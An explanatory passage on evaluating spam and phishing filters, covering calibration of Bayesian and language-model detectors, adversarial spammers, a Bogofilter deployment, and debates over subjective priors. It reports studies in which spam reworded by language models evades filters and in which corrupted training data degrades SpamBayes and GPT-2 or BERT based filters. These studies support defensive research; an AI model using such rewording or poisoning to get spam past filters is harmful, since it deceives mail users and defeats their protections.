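Recent tests on e-mail mostly concern phishing (messages that impersonate someone trustworthy to steal money or passwords), and they often use large language models instead of naive Bayes. Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (*JEV vs. LLMs*, 2026) gave 1,500 messages, about half of them phishing, to three language models and to Jev, a program that returns a decision and a confidence value but no text. Jev had the lowest Brier score, 0.170, and the language models scored between 0.176 and 0.232. Giving every message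 a probability of 50% would have scored 0.25. Even Jev's calibration error was 0.16, so its stated probabilities were typically about 16 percentage points from the actual frequencies.

We can learn little about full messages from these figures, because the programs received only details such as the sender, the subject line and the number of spelling errors. Malik and colleagues also ran each program only once and had no information about how the messages got their labels.

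A language model asked for a probability may also use only a few different values. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), two older models scored a whole collection of mail, and Claude Sonnet 4 used only eleven different values and GPT-4o only ten. Claude gave no value between 0.95 and 1, so a filter using its scores with a threshold of 0.999 could block only messages given a probability of 1. If even one of those messages were ham, the logarithmic score would be infinite.

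### What Graham's probability means

Graham's own filter supports his view that a probability can be mistaken but has a clear meaning. When a message contains fifteen words with spam probabilities of 0.99, as his typical spam did, his formula gives odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 that it is spam, which means nobody should ever see a ham message with that score. But in Peters's tests, nearly all the formula's mistakes had scores of almost exactly 0 or 1, and even random numbers usually got extreme scores.

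A small sample of mail can refute such a claim. Among twenty messages with the ten-word footer, about five will be ham. If 0.99998 were correct, the chance of finding even one ham message would be about 1 in 3,000. Confirming an extreme probability takes far more mail. By the rule of three, showing that at most one in 2,000 messages with a given score is ham would take about 6,000 messages with that score and no ham among them.

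A SpamAssassin total of 7 points can't be wrong in this way, because it isn't an estimate of how many messages with 7 points are spam. But if someone counted those messages and found that 98% were spam, "7 points" would have as clear a meaning as any probability. Zadrozny and Elkan's binning method does the same for naive Bayes. It uses only each score's position in the ranking and gets the probability by counting how many messages in each bin are spam. So a filter's scores can have the clear meaning that Graham valued without Bayes' theorem, even if its developer invented the points.

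Some filters don't use probabilities. *CyberCane* (2026), a paper on phishing, sets thresholds from the scores of known legitimate messages. The strictest of its three rules sets the threshold at the highest score any of those messages received. This avoids the calibration problem, but users then can't tell from the score how likely a particular message is to be spam.

Checking a probability also tests the assumptions behind it, including the class prior. Suppose a filter's likelihood ratios are accurate, but its owner assumes that half of all mail is spam when the real share is 20%. Only half of the messages it scores at 0.8 will be spam. The pattern of errors can help identify the cause. Too high a class prior makes every probability too high, while counting the same evidence repeatedly makes high probabilities too high and low ones too low.

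Even a well-calibrated score can be wrong about a recognisable group of messages. Suppose a corrected filter gives 0.9 to messages with the footer, 75% of which are spam, and to three times as many other messages, 95% of which are spam. Overall, 90% of these messages are spam, which matches the score, but the score is too high for those with the footer.

Suppose 75% of the messages that contain a certain footer and score 0.9 are spam. If equal numbers of messages with and without the footer get that score, it can't be well calibrated, because 105% of those without the footer would have to be spam. If three times as many messages without the footer get that score, and 95% of them are spam, then exactly 90% of all messages with that score are spam. The score is then well calibrated, but the filter still overstates the probability of spam for every message with the footer.

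## How results change when spammers adapt

An error rate on held-out mail describes messages that have already arrived. Using it to predict next month's errors means assuming that next month's mail will resemble the test mail, and the test provides no way to check this. A confidence interval doesn't solve the problem, because it accounts only for chance variation within one stream of mail. If the stream changes, the true error rate can move far outside the interval.

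Every forecast from data depends on some assumption of this kind, but there is a particular reason to doubt it for spam. Spammers earn nothing from messages that end up in the junk folder, so they have a motive to change what they send when filters improve. Cormack includes this conflict in his definition of spam as unwanted communication meant to arrive "notwithstanding measures to prevent its delivery". He also notes that spam can be profitable even if only one recipient in ten thousand responds, so senders can afford to keep trying when filters catch most of their messages.

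### A game between filter and sender

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) argue in *Adversarial Classification* that learning methods that follow gradual changes in the data aren't enough, because they don't account for mail that changes in response to the filter. They treat filtering as a game with two players. The filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from errors. The sender gains when spam reaches the inbox but loses some of the message's value with each change, if only because a heavily altered advertisement sells less. A sender who knows the filter looks for the least damaging changes that would bring the message's odds below the threshold, and makes them only if the loss is smaller than the gain from delivery.

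The filter's designer can do the same calculation and predict what the sender will do. The class prior and the frequencies in ham stay as they were. Only the probability of a message given spam changes:

P(message | spam, after adaptation) = sum of P(original | spam) over all originals that the sender would turn into this message

A message that the sender would leave alone counts as its own original.

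In an invented example, a blunt sales pitch makes up 5% of spam and 0.01% of ham, and a mild one makes up 0.1% of spam and 2% of ham. With a class prior of 50%, an ordinary filter gives the blunt pitch a 99.8% probability of being spam and the mild one 4.8%. If all the spammers who used the blunt pitch switch to the mild one, it makes up 5.1% of spam and its probability of being spam rises to 72%. Only legitimate senders still use the blunt pitch, so the filter should now deliver it.

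Dalvi and colleagues tested this idea on Ling-Spam, using a program to play the sender. They tried three assumptions about which changes the sender could make, and penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000 for blocking ham. Because their scoring also rewarded correct decisions, these penalties correspond to cost ratios of 5.5, 50.5 and 500.5. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed, with ranges covering the three assumptions.

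| Cost ratio (λ) | Naive Bayes, original spam | Naive Bayes, adapted spam | Filter that expects adaptation, adapted spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 94 | 408–481 | 93–164 |
| 50.5 | 124 | 413–481 | 123–196 |
| 500.5 | 165 | 414–481 | 164–229 |

Ordinary naive Bayes became almost useless when spammers adapted, while the filter designed to account for this lost little or no performance under two of the three assumptions. That filter blocked no legitimate messages in eight of the nine combinations and one in the ninth, while naive Bayes blocked one or two.

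These are best-case results for the new filter, because the simulated sender behaved exactly as the filter assumed, and real spammers may not. Each side knew the other's costs, and the sender did not expect the filter to anticipate its changes. The researchers also chose the sender's costs themselves. In two of the three versions, getting a message delivered was worth 20 times the cost of a single change.

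That figure is domain knowledge about spammers. Unlike the cost ratio λ, it describes what someone else wants, so the designer can be wrong about it.

Ordinary differences between collections reduced performance much less than deliberate adaptation did. Dalvi and colleagues trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on a different collection, leaving out the class prior. The results were only marginally worse than when they trained on the second collection. A filter that does well on unfamiliar mail can therefore still fail against a sender who is trying to evade it.

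### Spam reworded by language models

In *So Far, So Good*, Graham wrote that of the several ways spammers might try to evade filters, only rewriting their spam in more innocent language was likely to succeed, but he thought this would be too much work for them. Language models have since made such rewriting cheap. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword old spam for about 0.17 cents a message. They report that SpamAssassin misclassified up to 73.7% of the reworded spam as legitimate.

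That percentage comes from a test of 137 messages, of which 101 got through. The researchers had removed most of the headers so that the verdict would depend mainly on the text. Without those headers, SpamAssassin missed 91% of the spam even before rewording, and the test used only messages from the 9% it had caught. With full headers, it missed 38.3% of the original spam. Of the 1,135 messages it had caught in their original form, 107 (9.4%) got through after rewording. At that rate, rewording all the spam would raise the share missed from 38% to about 44%.

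The test also shows little about Bayesian filters, despite the paper's title. According to Apache SpamAssassin's documentation, the filter's Bayesian component stays inactive until it has learned from enough mail, by default at least 200 spam messages. Josten and Weis used the default configuration and report no training. The component can train itself on messages that the rules score as clearly spam or clearly ham, but all the mail in this experiment was spam, so anything it learned as ham was mislabeled. The component was therefore probably either inactive or badly trained. Josten and Weis say it is unclear how much the results depend on their choice of filter and on the age of the mail, which was almost 20 years old.

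Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested ten phishing detectors without extra training. Nine did worse on collections written by language models than on those written by people. The researchers scored each detector by the correlation between its verdicts and the labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31, and SecureNet, the best detector on human-written mail, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The collections also differed in other ways, so the researchers don't attribute the whole drop to language models.

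A more controlled comparison in the same paper used 1,600 phishing messages, each reworded by three methods, and detection differed significantly between the three versions. Detection also depended on which language model wrote the messages. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing messages written by a DeepSeek model, while another detector caught 87.8% of them. A detector's success rate on one model's phishing is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on another's.

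These tests don't isolate the effect on a well-trained naive Bayes filter. *PiMRef* (2025) reports that SpamAssassin missed most phishing even in conventional collections, and that the rules it applied mainly concerned headers and formatting. But *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* reports similar weaknesses in newer learning methods: filters built on the language models GPT-2 and BERT worked well on ordinary spam but were vulnerable to modified spam and corrupted training data.

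### Where Bayesian filters are still in use

Several mail systems still include a trainable Bayesian filter, usually alongside other methods. JAM Software's *Spam Scan Options* describes buttons for training SpamAssassin's Bayesian filter in a spam-scanning product. The mail server Kerio Connect also has a Bayesian filter, and its manual, GFI's *Bayesian self-learning in Kerio Connect*, says one reason is that the filter adapts, whereas fixed rules let in more and more spam as spam "mutates".

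Rspamd, another open-source filter, used only Bayes to classify text until its developer added an optional connection to OpenAI's models. Rspamd (2024) published test results for both. The percentages below leave out messages on which a classifier gave no verdict.

| Classifier | Ham blocked | Spam missed | Messages given a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, trained on 1,102 messages | 22 of 1,739 (1.3%) | 49 of 784 (6.3%) | 97.9% |
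| GPT-4o, no training on mail | 25 of 282 (8.9%) | 9 of 187 (4.8%) | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no training on mail | 35 of 298 (11.7%) | 69 of 198 (34.8%) | 95.2% |

The comparison isn't fair to the language models, because they classified a different and poorer sample, including ham that even people might mistake for spam. Both models are also old. The figures still show why a Bayesian filter remains attractive to someone who has sorted mail to train it on. The Bayesian filter took about 5 milliseconds per message, whereas GPT-4o took about half a second. Rspamd therefore sends the language model only messages that its other methods haven't already settled. According to the transcript of *Enhancing email spam detection with LLMs* (2025), a talk at the software conference FOSDEM, Rspamd's developer still called the use of language models "mostly a kind of experimental feature".

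### A year of Bogofilter at one company

A filter in daily use faces real spammers, so nobody has to simulate them. In April 2003, VHA, an American hospital alliance, installed Bogofilter for more than 2,000 accounts. Blosser and Josephsen (2004), in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter*, estimate that it blocked 98% to 99% of spam for over a year. They saw spammers try many ways around it, but none worked for long.

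Users reported five wrongly blocked messages. Blosser and Josephsen count two of them as genuine filter errors on business mail. One, from an employee reward programme, looked almost exactly like spam. The other was a staff survey with a Spanish section, which the filter blocked because Spanish words had previously appeared mainly in spam.

Both results depend on what people noticed. Blosser and Josephsen relied on user reports, mail logs and their own inspection to estimate the share of spam blocked. This is fairly good evidence, because users see the spam that reaches them, and some at VHA called the support desk if they got more than a few spam messages a week. The count of two errors is much weaker evidence. The filter refused suspected spam before delivery, so recipients never saw it, and people learned of an error only if the sender followed up or the recipient noticed that a message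 was missing.

By the paper's figures, the filter let through at least 225,000 messages a month, so two errors in a year would be fewer than one per million legitimate messages. On X's mail, where every message had a correct label, Bogofilter blocked about one legitimate message in 1,300. Unreported errors probably account for most of the difference.

Two administrators spent most of a week sorting more than 220,000 messages to train the filter. They discarded about half as automatic mail and set aside nearly 20,000 as too ambiguous to label. Afterwards, one administrator spent four hours a week checking messages that users reported, and training on 15 to 20 of them a day was enough.

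### What retraining requires

VHA updated its filter every night, and its experience supports the usual reply that a filter can keep up with spammers if it keeps learning. On X's mail, too, the learning filters held steady or improved while the fixed rules missed more and more spam. But retraining also depends on the assumption that future mail will resemble recent mail. It can't help with the first messages of a new kind, and it helps with later ones only if somebody labels the first ones soon enough.

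The filter's designer must also decide how much old mail to keep for training. Dalvi and colleagues ran their game for many rounds, each time training a new model on only the latest round. In the version they report, the results never settled. The filter learned to catch the sender's latest changes, so the sender dropped them. After retraining on mail without those changes, the filter no longer caught them, and the sender could use them again.

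The labels need to be correct as well as prompt. SpamAssassin learns automatically by default, and its *Basic Configuration* warns that spam that matches none of the rules can enter the training data as ham. The most successful evasions then train the filter to accept similar messages. When Rspamd tried using a language model to label the training mail, the model missed 68 of 196 spam messages. The Bayesian filter trained on its labels blocked 43 of 312 ham messages and left about a third of the mail unclassified.

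Users also make mistakes when they report mail. Two of the five false positives at VHA occurred because people had reported mail as spam when they or a colleague wanted it. Another user reported a home-improvement list's messages about roofing as spam and its messages about gardening as legitimate. An administrator therefore checked every report before the filter learned from it.

Users' corrections also tend to be one-sided, because people notice spam in the inbox but, as Cormack points out, read the junk folder irregularly or never. Blosser and Josephsen's system learned mainly from reported spam, and they recognised that it would become more likely to block legitimate mail as more words appeared in its database only as signs of spam.

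Even prompt and correct labels may not be enough, because spammers can send mail designed to corrupt the training. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), using the public Enron collection. The hostile messages were all correctly labeled as spam. When they made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of ham. They were much longer than normal messages, so they made up far more than 1% of the text. An earlier experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, described in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), lowered a filter's precision from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

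Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first adjusted the thresholds to suit the corrupted scores. This stopped the filter from classifying ham as spam, but it then labelled almost all spam "unsure". The second measured how each new message would affect the filter's errors on mail with known labels, and rejected any that did too much harm. In a small trial, it caught every message designed to disrupt the filter generally and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against messages designed to block one particular future e-mail, because their effect might not show up in errors on mail that had already arrived.

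## Why empiricists distrust subjective priors, and what Bayesians reply

Running a spam filter takes judgement at every stage, including how much old mail to keep for retraining. Empiricists, who hold that conclusions should rest on observation and not on prior opinion, can accept most of these judgements. They object to entering an opinion into the calculation as a probability, where it counts the same way as evidence.

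### One person's opinion

In *Objections to Bayesian statistics*, Gelman (2008) makes the case against Bayesian methods in the voice of an imagined critic. Gelman is himself a Bayesian, and the piece began as an April Fool's blog post, but he decided the arguments deserved to be taken seriously. The critic asks, "Why should I believe your subjective prior?" and argues that anyone who really believed it could save a lot of effort by giving the Bayesian the data and asking for the resulting opinion.

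The critic also finds it suspicious that Bayesians keep choosing the few priors that make the algebra easy, out of infinitely many possible ones. Robinson's beta prior for rare words is one of these. The critic doesn't trust most scientists to choose priors well either. Citing a 1986 article by the statistician Bradley Efron, the critic notes that Bayesian theory takes a great deal of thought to apply sensibly, and compares recommending it to scientists with giving the neighbourhood children the key to a fighter jet.

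Efron uses drug approval as an example in *Modern Science and the Bayesian-Frequentist Controversy*. He writes that the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't care how well Pfizer expects its new drug to work, because the agency "wants objective proof". Pfizer may reasonably rely on that expectation when planning its own research.

Efron accepts priors that are based on counts. A friend who was expecting twin boys asked him how likely they were to be identical. Her doctor had told her that a third of twins are identical, so the prior odds were 1 to 2. Identical twins are always the same sex and other twins only half the time, so learning that both were boys gave a likelihood ratio of 2 and made the odds even. A class prior counted from a person's own mail is the same kind of number. Efron sees a problem when nobody has such a count or when experts disagree about it.

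Joseph Kadane, a subjective Bayesian, replies in *Comment on Article by Gelman* (2008) that nobody "should" believe his prior. He thinks an author must give readers the reasons for the prior and for the rest of the model, and readers who find the reasons weak can stop reading. An author can, however, establish objectively that a given prior, model and set of data lead to a particular posterior. If two people start from the same three and get different posteriors, at least one has made a provable error. Kadane is less worried about convenient formulas, since a prior only has to capture the main features of an expert's opinion, and mixtures of the convenient curves can reproduce other shapes.

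Readers can more easily decline an author's prior if the paper reports the evidence separately. In *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective*, the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends that scientists publish likelihood ratios and raw data, and leave posteriors to the reader. The message "Free prize draw Monday" had a likelihood ratio of 15 whatever anyone thought about the share of spam. But this approach works only if each hypothesis gives the data a definite probability. The hypothesis "this word is more common in spam" doesn't, because it doesn't specify how much more common. To get a likelihood ratio, somebody must say how plausible each possible difference is, which reintroduces a prior.

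Kadane's reply suits a paper, which a reader can put down, better than it suits decisions made on other people's behalf, such as the FDA's. VHA's filter, for example, refused suspected spam before delivery, so its users could not substitute their own assumptions.

In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials. In its summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the agency asks companies to specify the prior before the trial, justify it and address how it influences the results. When the prior contains substantial information from outside the trial, the draft no longer insists that trial designers limit how often an ineffective drug would pass. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, describe this as a major break with the past. They see the logic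 of it, because the usual calculation assumes that the drug has no effect, which earlier evidence may already contradict. But they also see the danger that a company will choose an optimistic prior, so they want companies to state the prior clearly and reviewers to be able to assess how much it changes the result.

The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian clinical trials describes a prior as information from before the study instead of as a belief, so the agency hasn't started accepting Pfizer's opinion. Gelman and his co-authors welcome that description. According to Witold Więcek (2026), in *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials*, five of the six uses the draft lists involve borrowing data from other trials or groups of patients. A commenter under his post adds that when people say the FDA "rejected Bayes", it has often rejected the borrowed data. Whether borrowed data apply is also a question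 for spam filters when a class prior comes from a count of somebody else's mail.

### Whether data can count against a prior

In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, Gelman and Hennig (2017) argue that nobody can refute a strictly subjective prior. Under the subjectivist's rules, you fix the prior before seeing the data and then change your opinion only through Bayes' theorem. They imagine somebody who assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter and then sees twenty 0s, followed by twenty 1s and ten more 0s. The rules never allow this person to drop the assumption.

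Suppose the 1s are spam messages containing a certain word and the 0s are ham messages containing it. With a uniform prior, which treats every possible spam rate as equally plausible, the probability that the next such message is spam is (1 + 20) / (2 + 50), or 40%. Most people who saw the sequence would expect ham. A random ordering of these fifty messages would have about 25 unbroken runs of spam or ham, but this sequence has three.

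Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers reply to Gelman and Hennig in *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. A prior and a model together give a probability for every possible result. Once the result is known, anyone can check which prior gave it a higher probability.

Take a new word that turns up in ten messages, eight of them spam. Under a uniform prior, all eleven possible counts from 0 to 10 are equally probable, so this result had a probability of 1/11, or 0.091. A Beta(10,10) prior, which is equivalent to ten imaginary spam messages and ten imaginary ham messages, favours counts near five. It gives:

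P(8 of 10) = 45 × B(18, 12) / B(10, 10) = 0.067

Here 45 is the number of ways to choose eight messages from ten, and B is the beta function, which makes the area under a beta curve equal to 1. The uniform prior therefore did better by a factor of 1.36. The table also includes two other possible results and SpamBayes's default prior, which in this notation is Beta(0.225, 0.225).

| Spam among 10 messages | Uniform prior | Beta(10,10) | SpamBayes |
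|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.200 | 0.034 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.067 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.005 | 0.290 |

One word is poor evidence about words in general, but a filter's database has thousands. If spam and ham are equally common in the training mail, the uniform prior implies that 67% of the words found in exactly two messages will have appeared only in spam or only in ham. Beta(10,10) implies 52%, and SpamBayes's prior implies 84%. Anyone with a trained filter could check these percentages by counting such words, though duplicate copies of the same spam would have to be removed first.

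Gronau and Wagenmakers use an experiment that Emily Rosa designed when she was nine. Fifteen practitioners of therapeutic touch, whose proponents claim to sense a "human energy field", tried to tell which of their hands was under hers. They were right 70 times out of 150. Pure guessing predicted this result about 5 times better than the prior of a cautious believer, who expected success rates just above 50%, and 26 times better than the prior of an optimist, who expected about 75%. The cautious prior therefore predicted the result about 5 times better than the optimistic one. The example also shows that a likelihood ratio can depend on a prior, because the evidence against the practitioners is 5 to 1 or 26 to 1 depending on which believer's prior is used.

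The statistician Christian Robert objects to using such scores to choose a prior and then analysing the same data with that prior, because this counts the data twice. Gronau and Wagenmakers agree that this would be wrong and say that they only want to rank the priors. Spam filter developers can avoid the problem by choosing the prior on one set of messages and testing the filter on another.

For a single word, the evidence for one smooth prior over another also stops growing as more messages arrive. If 80% of messages with the word are spam in the long run, the Bayes factor for the uniform prior over Beta(10,10) levels off at about 16 to 1.

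More seriously, comparing priors can't expose an assumption they all share. Every prior in the table ignores the order of the messages, so their relative scores are the same whether the spam comes in one block or is scattered throughout. For drug trials, Gelman and his co-authors recommend a different check: simulate new data from the fitted model and look for systematic differences from the real data. Here, a simulated sequence would have about 25 runs of consecutive spam or non-spam messages, so a real sequence with only three would immediately reveal the problem. Gelman and his co-authors add that researchers may then need to revise the prior or the rest of the model. So people can test priors, but a Bayesian who acts on a failed test in this way has given up the strict rule that Gelman and Hennig criticise.

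### How far opinions converge

Two people who analyse the same data with different priors will usually get different answers. Bayesians often reply that the difference disappears as data accumulate, and David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem to that effect in 1962. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains the theorem through two people who watch the same stream of data forever. If Ann gives an event a probability above zero whenever Bob does, Bob can be certain, by his own probabilities, that their forecasts will merge. Forecasts merge when the largest gap between the two people's probabilities for any future event, including events that depend on the whole infinite future, shrinks to zero. If the condition also holds the other way round, Ann can be certain too.

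The lecture simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%, when the true rate is 65%. After 600 tosses, they put the probability of heads on the next toss at 63.5% and 64.7%. But they still differ by 23 percentage points on some questions about the long run, such as whether the share of heads will settle below a particular value. In 80 further simulations, with coins drawn from the sceptic's prior, the largest gap averaged 49 points after 500 tosses and 30 points after 2,000, and few words in a spam filter's database occur that often.

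The theorem's condition rules out certain kinds of dogmatism. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain of 75%, no number of tosses will change either person's mind. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. Similarly, if a designer assigned zero probability to junk coming from university addresses, no evidence would change that belief.

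Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on its Bayesian interpretation, the theorem concerns only what a Bayesian believes will happen. For example, both people in the coin simulation spread their belief smoothly over all possible rates, so both gave zero probability to a long-run rate of exactly 65%. The theorem therefore doesn't cover that coin, and QuantEcon needs a different result to explain why their beliefs still converge.

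People can also converge on the wrong answer. If the true process isn't among the possibilities someone considers, the posterior may settle on the closest wrong one, and the forecasts may stay wrong. Two users of naive Bayes may start with very different word-level priors. If both accept the independence assumption and half of their mail is spam, they will still eventually agree that a message with the ten-word footer is 99.998% likely to be spam, when the correct figure is 75%.

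Two filters can give a message nearly equal spam probabilities and still classify it differently. If one person's filter gives it 0.992 and another's gives it 0.998, only the second marks it as spam at a threshold of 0.995.

Gelman's critic repeats a related complaint by the applied statistician Andrew Ehrenberg, who asked why anyone would bother with a weak prior, or collect data if they had a strong one. He thought that Bayesians ducked the issue of priors in between. SpamBayes is evidence that a weak prior can matter. Its prior for a word has less weight than a single message, yet removing it was "a disaster" in the developers' tests, because so many words are rare. The reply about strong priors is less comfortable for Bayesians, because someone with a strong prior can still learn from data but may need more of it than they will ever get.

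### Doing without priors

David Wolpert showed in the 1990s that learning always requires some assumption, which is a problem for an empiricist who would prefer to have no priors at all. For example, a filter that looks only for "free" and "prize" can distinguish four kinds of message: those with neither word, only "free", only "prize", or both. If the training mail contains the first three kinds but no message with both words, it is perfectly consistent with such messages being spam and with their being ham. Whichever the filter guesses, it will be right in only one of those two cases.

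The same holds for twenty unseen kinds of message, which could divide into spam and ham in 1,048,576 ways. For every division in which a filter gets fifteen kinds right, reversing every label gives another in which it gets five right, so every filter averages ten across all divisions. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proves a general version for cases where all errors count equally. Loosely speaking, for any two learning methods, the first does better on unseen cases in as many possible worlds as the second does. This holds even if one method picks the filter with the best cross-validation results and the other picks the worst.

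The theorem does not justify picking filters at random, because treating all divisions as equally likely is itself a prior. It is a strange one, since it implies that old mail contains no information about new kinds of message, and anyone who trains a filter has already rejected it. The theorem also doesn't cover the kinds of message that appear in the training mail, and much spam is repetitive. In the working paper's abstract, Wolpert adds that the result changes for some other error measures, such as squared error.

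Wolpert's work rules out learning without assumptions. In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, he concludes that anyone who trusts a method because it fits the training data is implicitly assuming something about the physical universe. But the assumption needn't be a degree of belief. A frequentist can assume that next month's mail will resemble this month's without attaching a probability to it, and that assumption is enough to justify testing on held-out mail.

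Methods with no prior can also depend on an unchecked assumption. Efron describes a study that measured the activity of 3,226 genes in two genetic types of breast tumour. He checked each gene for a difference between the types, using a standard test that he calls "completely devoid of prior opinion", and 18% of the genes passed the usual 5% threshold. However, the test assumes that the tumours are independent of one another, and the measurements for one type were correlated in groups of four. When Efron estimated from the data what chance alone would produce, far fewer genes appeared to differ between the types. As in naive Bayes, a false independence assumption had made the evidence look stronger than it was.

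Yudkowsky goes further and argues that frequentist methods are the more subjective ones. Suppose a coin lands tails five times and then heads. If the experimenter planned to toss it six times, the chance that a fair coin would give at least five tails is 7/64, or 11%. If the plan was to toss until the first head, the chance of at least five tails before it is 1/32, or 3%. By the usual 5% standard, the same six tosses are significant only under the second plan. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the plan. Under either one, this sequence is 3.8 times as probable with a coin that lands tails 75% of the time as with a fair coin.

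He also wrote a program that tossed a simulated fair coin up to 500 times and stopped as soon as the result was significant at the 5% level. It found a significant result 30% of the time. When he changed the stopping rule to a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of a particular biased coin, the program was wrong only 3.2% of the time. This is a good argument for likelihood ratios, but he supports it by counting how often each method goes wrong over many repetitions, which is a frequentist standard.

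Gelman (2014) writes that the probabilities he uses are no more subjective than the standard models in frequentist textbooks. In a comment under Więcek's post, he objects to calling the prior a state of belief while treating the data model "as if it's been handed down from the heavens". The ten-word footer example supports this objection. The independence assumption, which is part of the data model, makes the odds of spam 19,683 times too high, while using a class prior of 50% when the true share is 20% makes them only four times too high. Gelman and Hennig add that the 5% significance level is a kind of tuning constant, and that even a frequentist probability requires someone to decide which set of cases to count.

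The philosopher Deborah Mayo accepts that people make such choices everywhere but denies that this makes all methods equally subjective. In *Objective/subjective, dirty hands and all that*, a 2014 blog post, she argues that a method is objective if it lets us work out how the choices affect the result and how often the method would mislead us. Whatever someone's reason for choosing a test too weak to detect an effect, others can still calculate how weak it is and conclude that a negative result shows little. The rule of three is one such calculation, and it shows how little the 1998 filter's perfect record on 76 ham messages proved.

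A commenter on Mayo's post objected that Bayesians and frequentists do the same thing, since both work out the objective consequences of clearly stated subjective assumptions. Mayo answered that a statistical inference must end in a claim about the world, so someone has to show that the assumptions are approximately true or allow for the ways they fail. This is her main disagreement with Kadane, who thinks people can objectively establish only what follows from the assumptions.

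Her standard allows priors, but a prior fails it when nobody can find out how often relying on that prior leads to error. SpamBayes has a prior, and its developers measured how often the filter went wrong with different settings. Gelman replied to her that people can base priors on hard data, as they do with the other parts of a model.

### Whether a tuned constant is still a prior

Whether a number is a prior depends on which evidence it comes before. For someone who installs SpamBayes today, the assumed spam probability of 0.5 for an unknown word is a prior, because the program uses it before it has processed any of that person's mail. It is partly a result for the developers, who compared several values on their own sorted mail. Similarly, the figure of one third that Efron's doctor gave was a result of counting other people's twins, but a prior for these two boys.

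Bayesians disagree about whether it is Bayesian to estimate a prior from the data and then use it in Bayes' theorem, a method statisticians call empirical Bayes. Kadane writes that people don't generally regard it as Bayesian. One of his reasons is that it treats the estimated prior as if it were known exactly, and so understates the uncertainty. Gelman's critic calls it a cop-out that uses the data twice. Efron is enthusiastic about it because large collections of similar cases let statisticians estimate what they would otherwise have to guess.

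His gene study shows how. One gene, together with 35 others, had a particular test score. If no gene differed between the types of tumour, about 9 of the 3,226 genes would have had that score by chance. He therefore estimates that 9 / 36, or 25%, of these genes are false leads. The calculation can also be read as Bayes' theorem with a prior estimated from all the genes. With one gene, nobody could have estimated that prior. (The correlation between tumours means that the figure of 9 may be too low.)

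A spam filter has the same advantage, since its database may hold tens of thousands of words. But treating those words as similar cases is also an assumption. Gelman's critic, who has lived in a few of the fifty American states and visited nearly all the others, ridicules the assumption that the states are similar cases. Words differ too, and an HTML code may not behave like a surname. Kadane replies that frequentists make an equivalent assumption whenever they treat observations as independent.

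The more a constant was shaped by testing, the less its success supports personal judgement. Robinson suggested 0.5 for unknown words before the main tests, and nobody managed to improve on it, so his judgement held up in that case. The developers replaced his starting value of 1 for the strength of the prior with 0.45. That value can be read as a belief about how words in general behave, but they chose it because the filter made fewer mistakes. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, remarks that anyone who selects priors for their good properties is as much a frequentist as any other.

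### From thousands of messages to a single hypothesis

People also use priors for questions that come up only once. In *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Yudkowsky discusses the ten trillionth decimal digit of pi, which he believed nobody had yet computed. There is only one such digit, so a strict frequentist can't count how often it is 4 and won't give a probability that it is. Yudkowsky thinks this refusal is foolish, because it could mean passing up a bet of $1 to win $1,000 that the digit isn't 4.

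He also imagines someone born with a prior of 90% for winning the lottery. This person is consistent and, judging by that prior, has no reason to change it. Buying a ticket gives some evidence by Gronau and Wagenmakers's method, although it won't reveal the correct probability, since the ticket will only win or lose. Losing had a probability of 10% under this person's prior and almost 100% under the ordinary one, so a single lost ticket favours the ordinary prior by nearly 10 to 1. Three lost tickets in independent draws favour it by nearly 1,000 to 1.

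If a hypothesis will never be settled, there is no label to score anyone's probability against. Suppose two historians disagree about whether a dead king dictated an unsigned letter. One starts with a probability of 10% and the other with 60%. If the letter's style has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of dictation, they end at 25% and 82%. More evidence would bring their estimates closer together, but none survives.

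The success of spam filters only weakly supports either historian. A filter's prior for a word can be quite wrong and do little harm once the word has appeared in a hundred messages, but the historians' priors matter because so little evidence follows them. Developers also had thousands of similar cases to use in adjusting the filter's prior, whereas the historians would first have to decide which other letters, kings or disputes are similar enough to count.

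If each historian had given probabilities for hundreds of disputes that later evidence resolved, one could test the historians instead of the hypothesis by checking whether those probabilities were well calibrated. Gelman and Hennig note that subjective priors are often overconfident in practice, which is a reason to check them this way. A good record would be some evidence for the historian's opinion about the letter, but only if unresolved disputes are like resolved ones, and they may well be harder.

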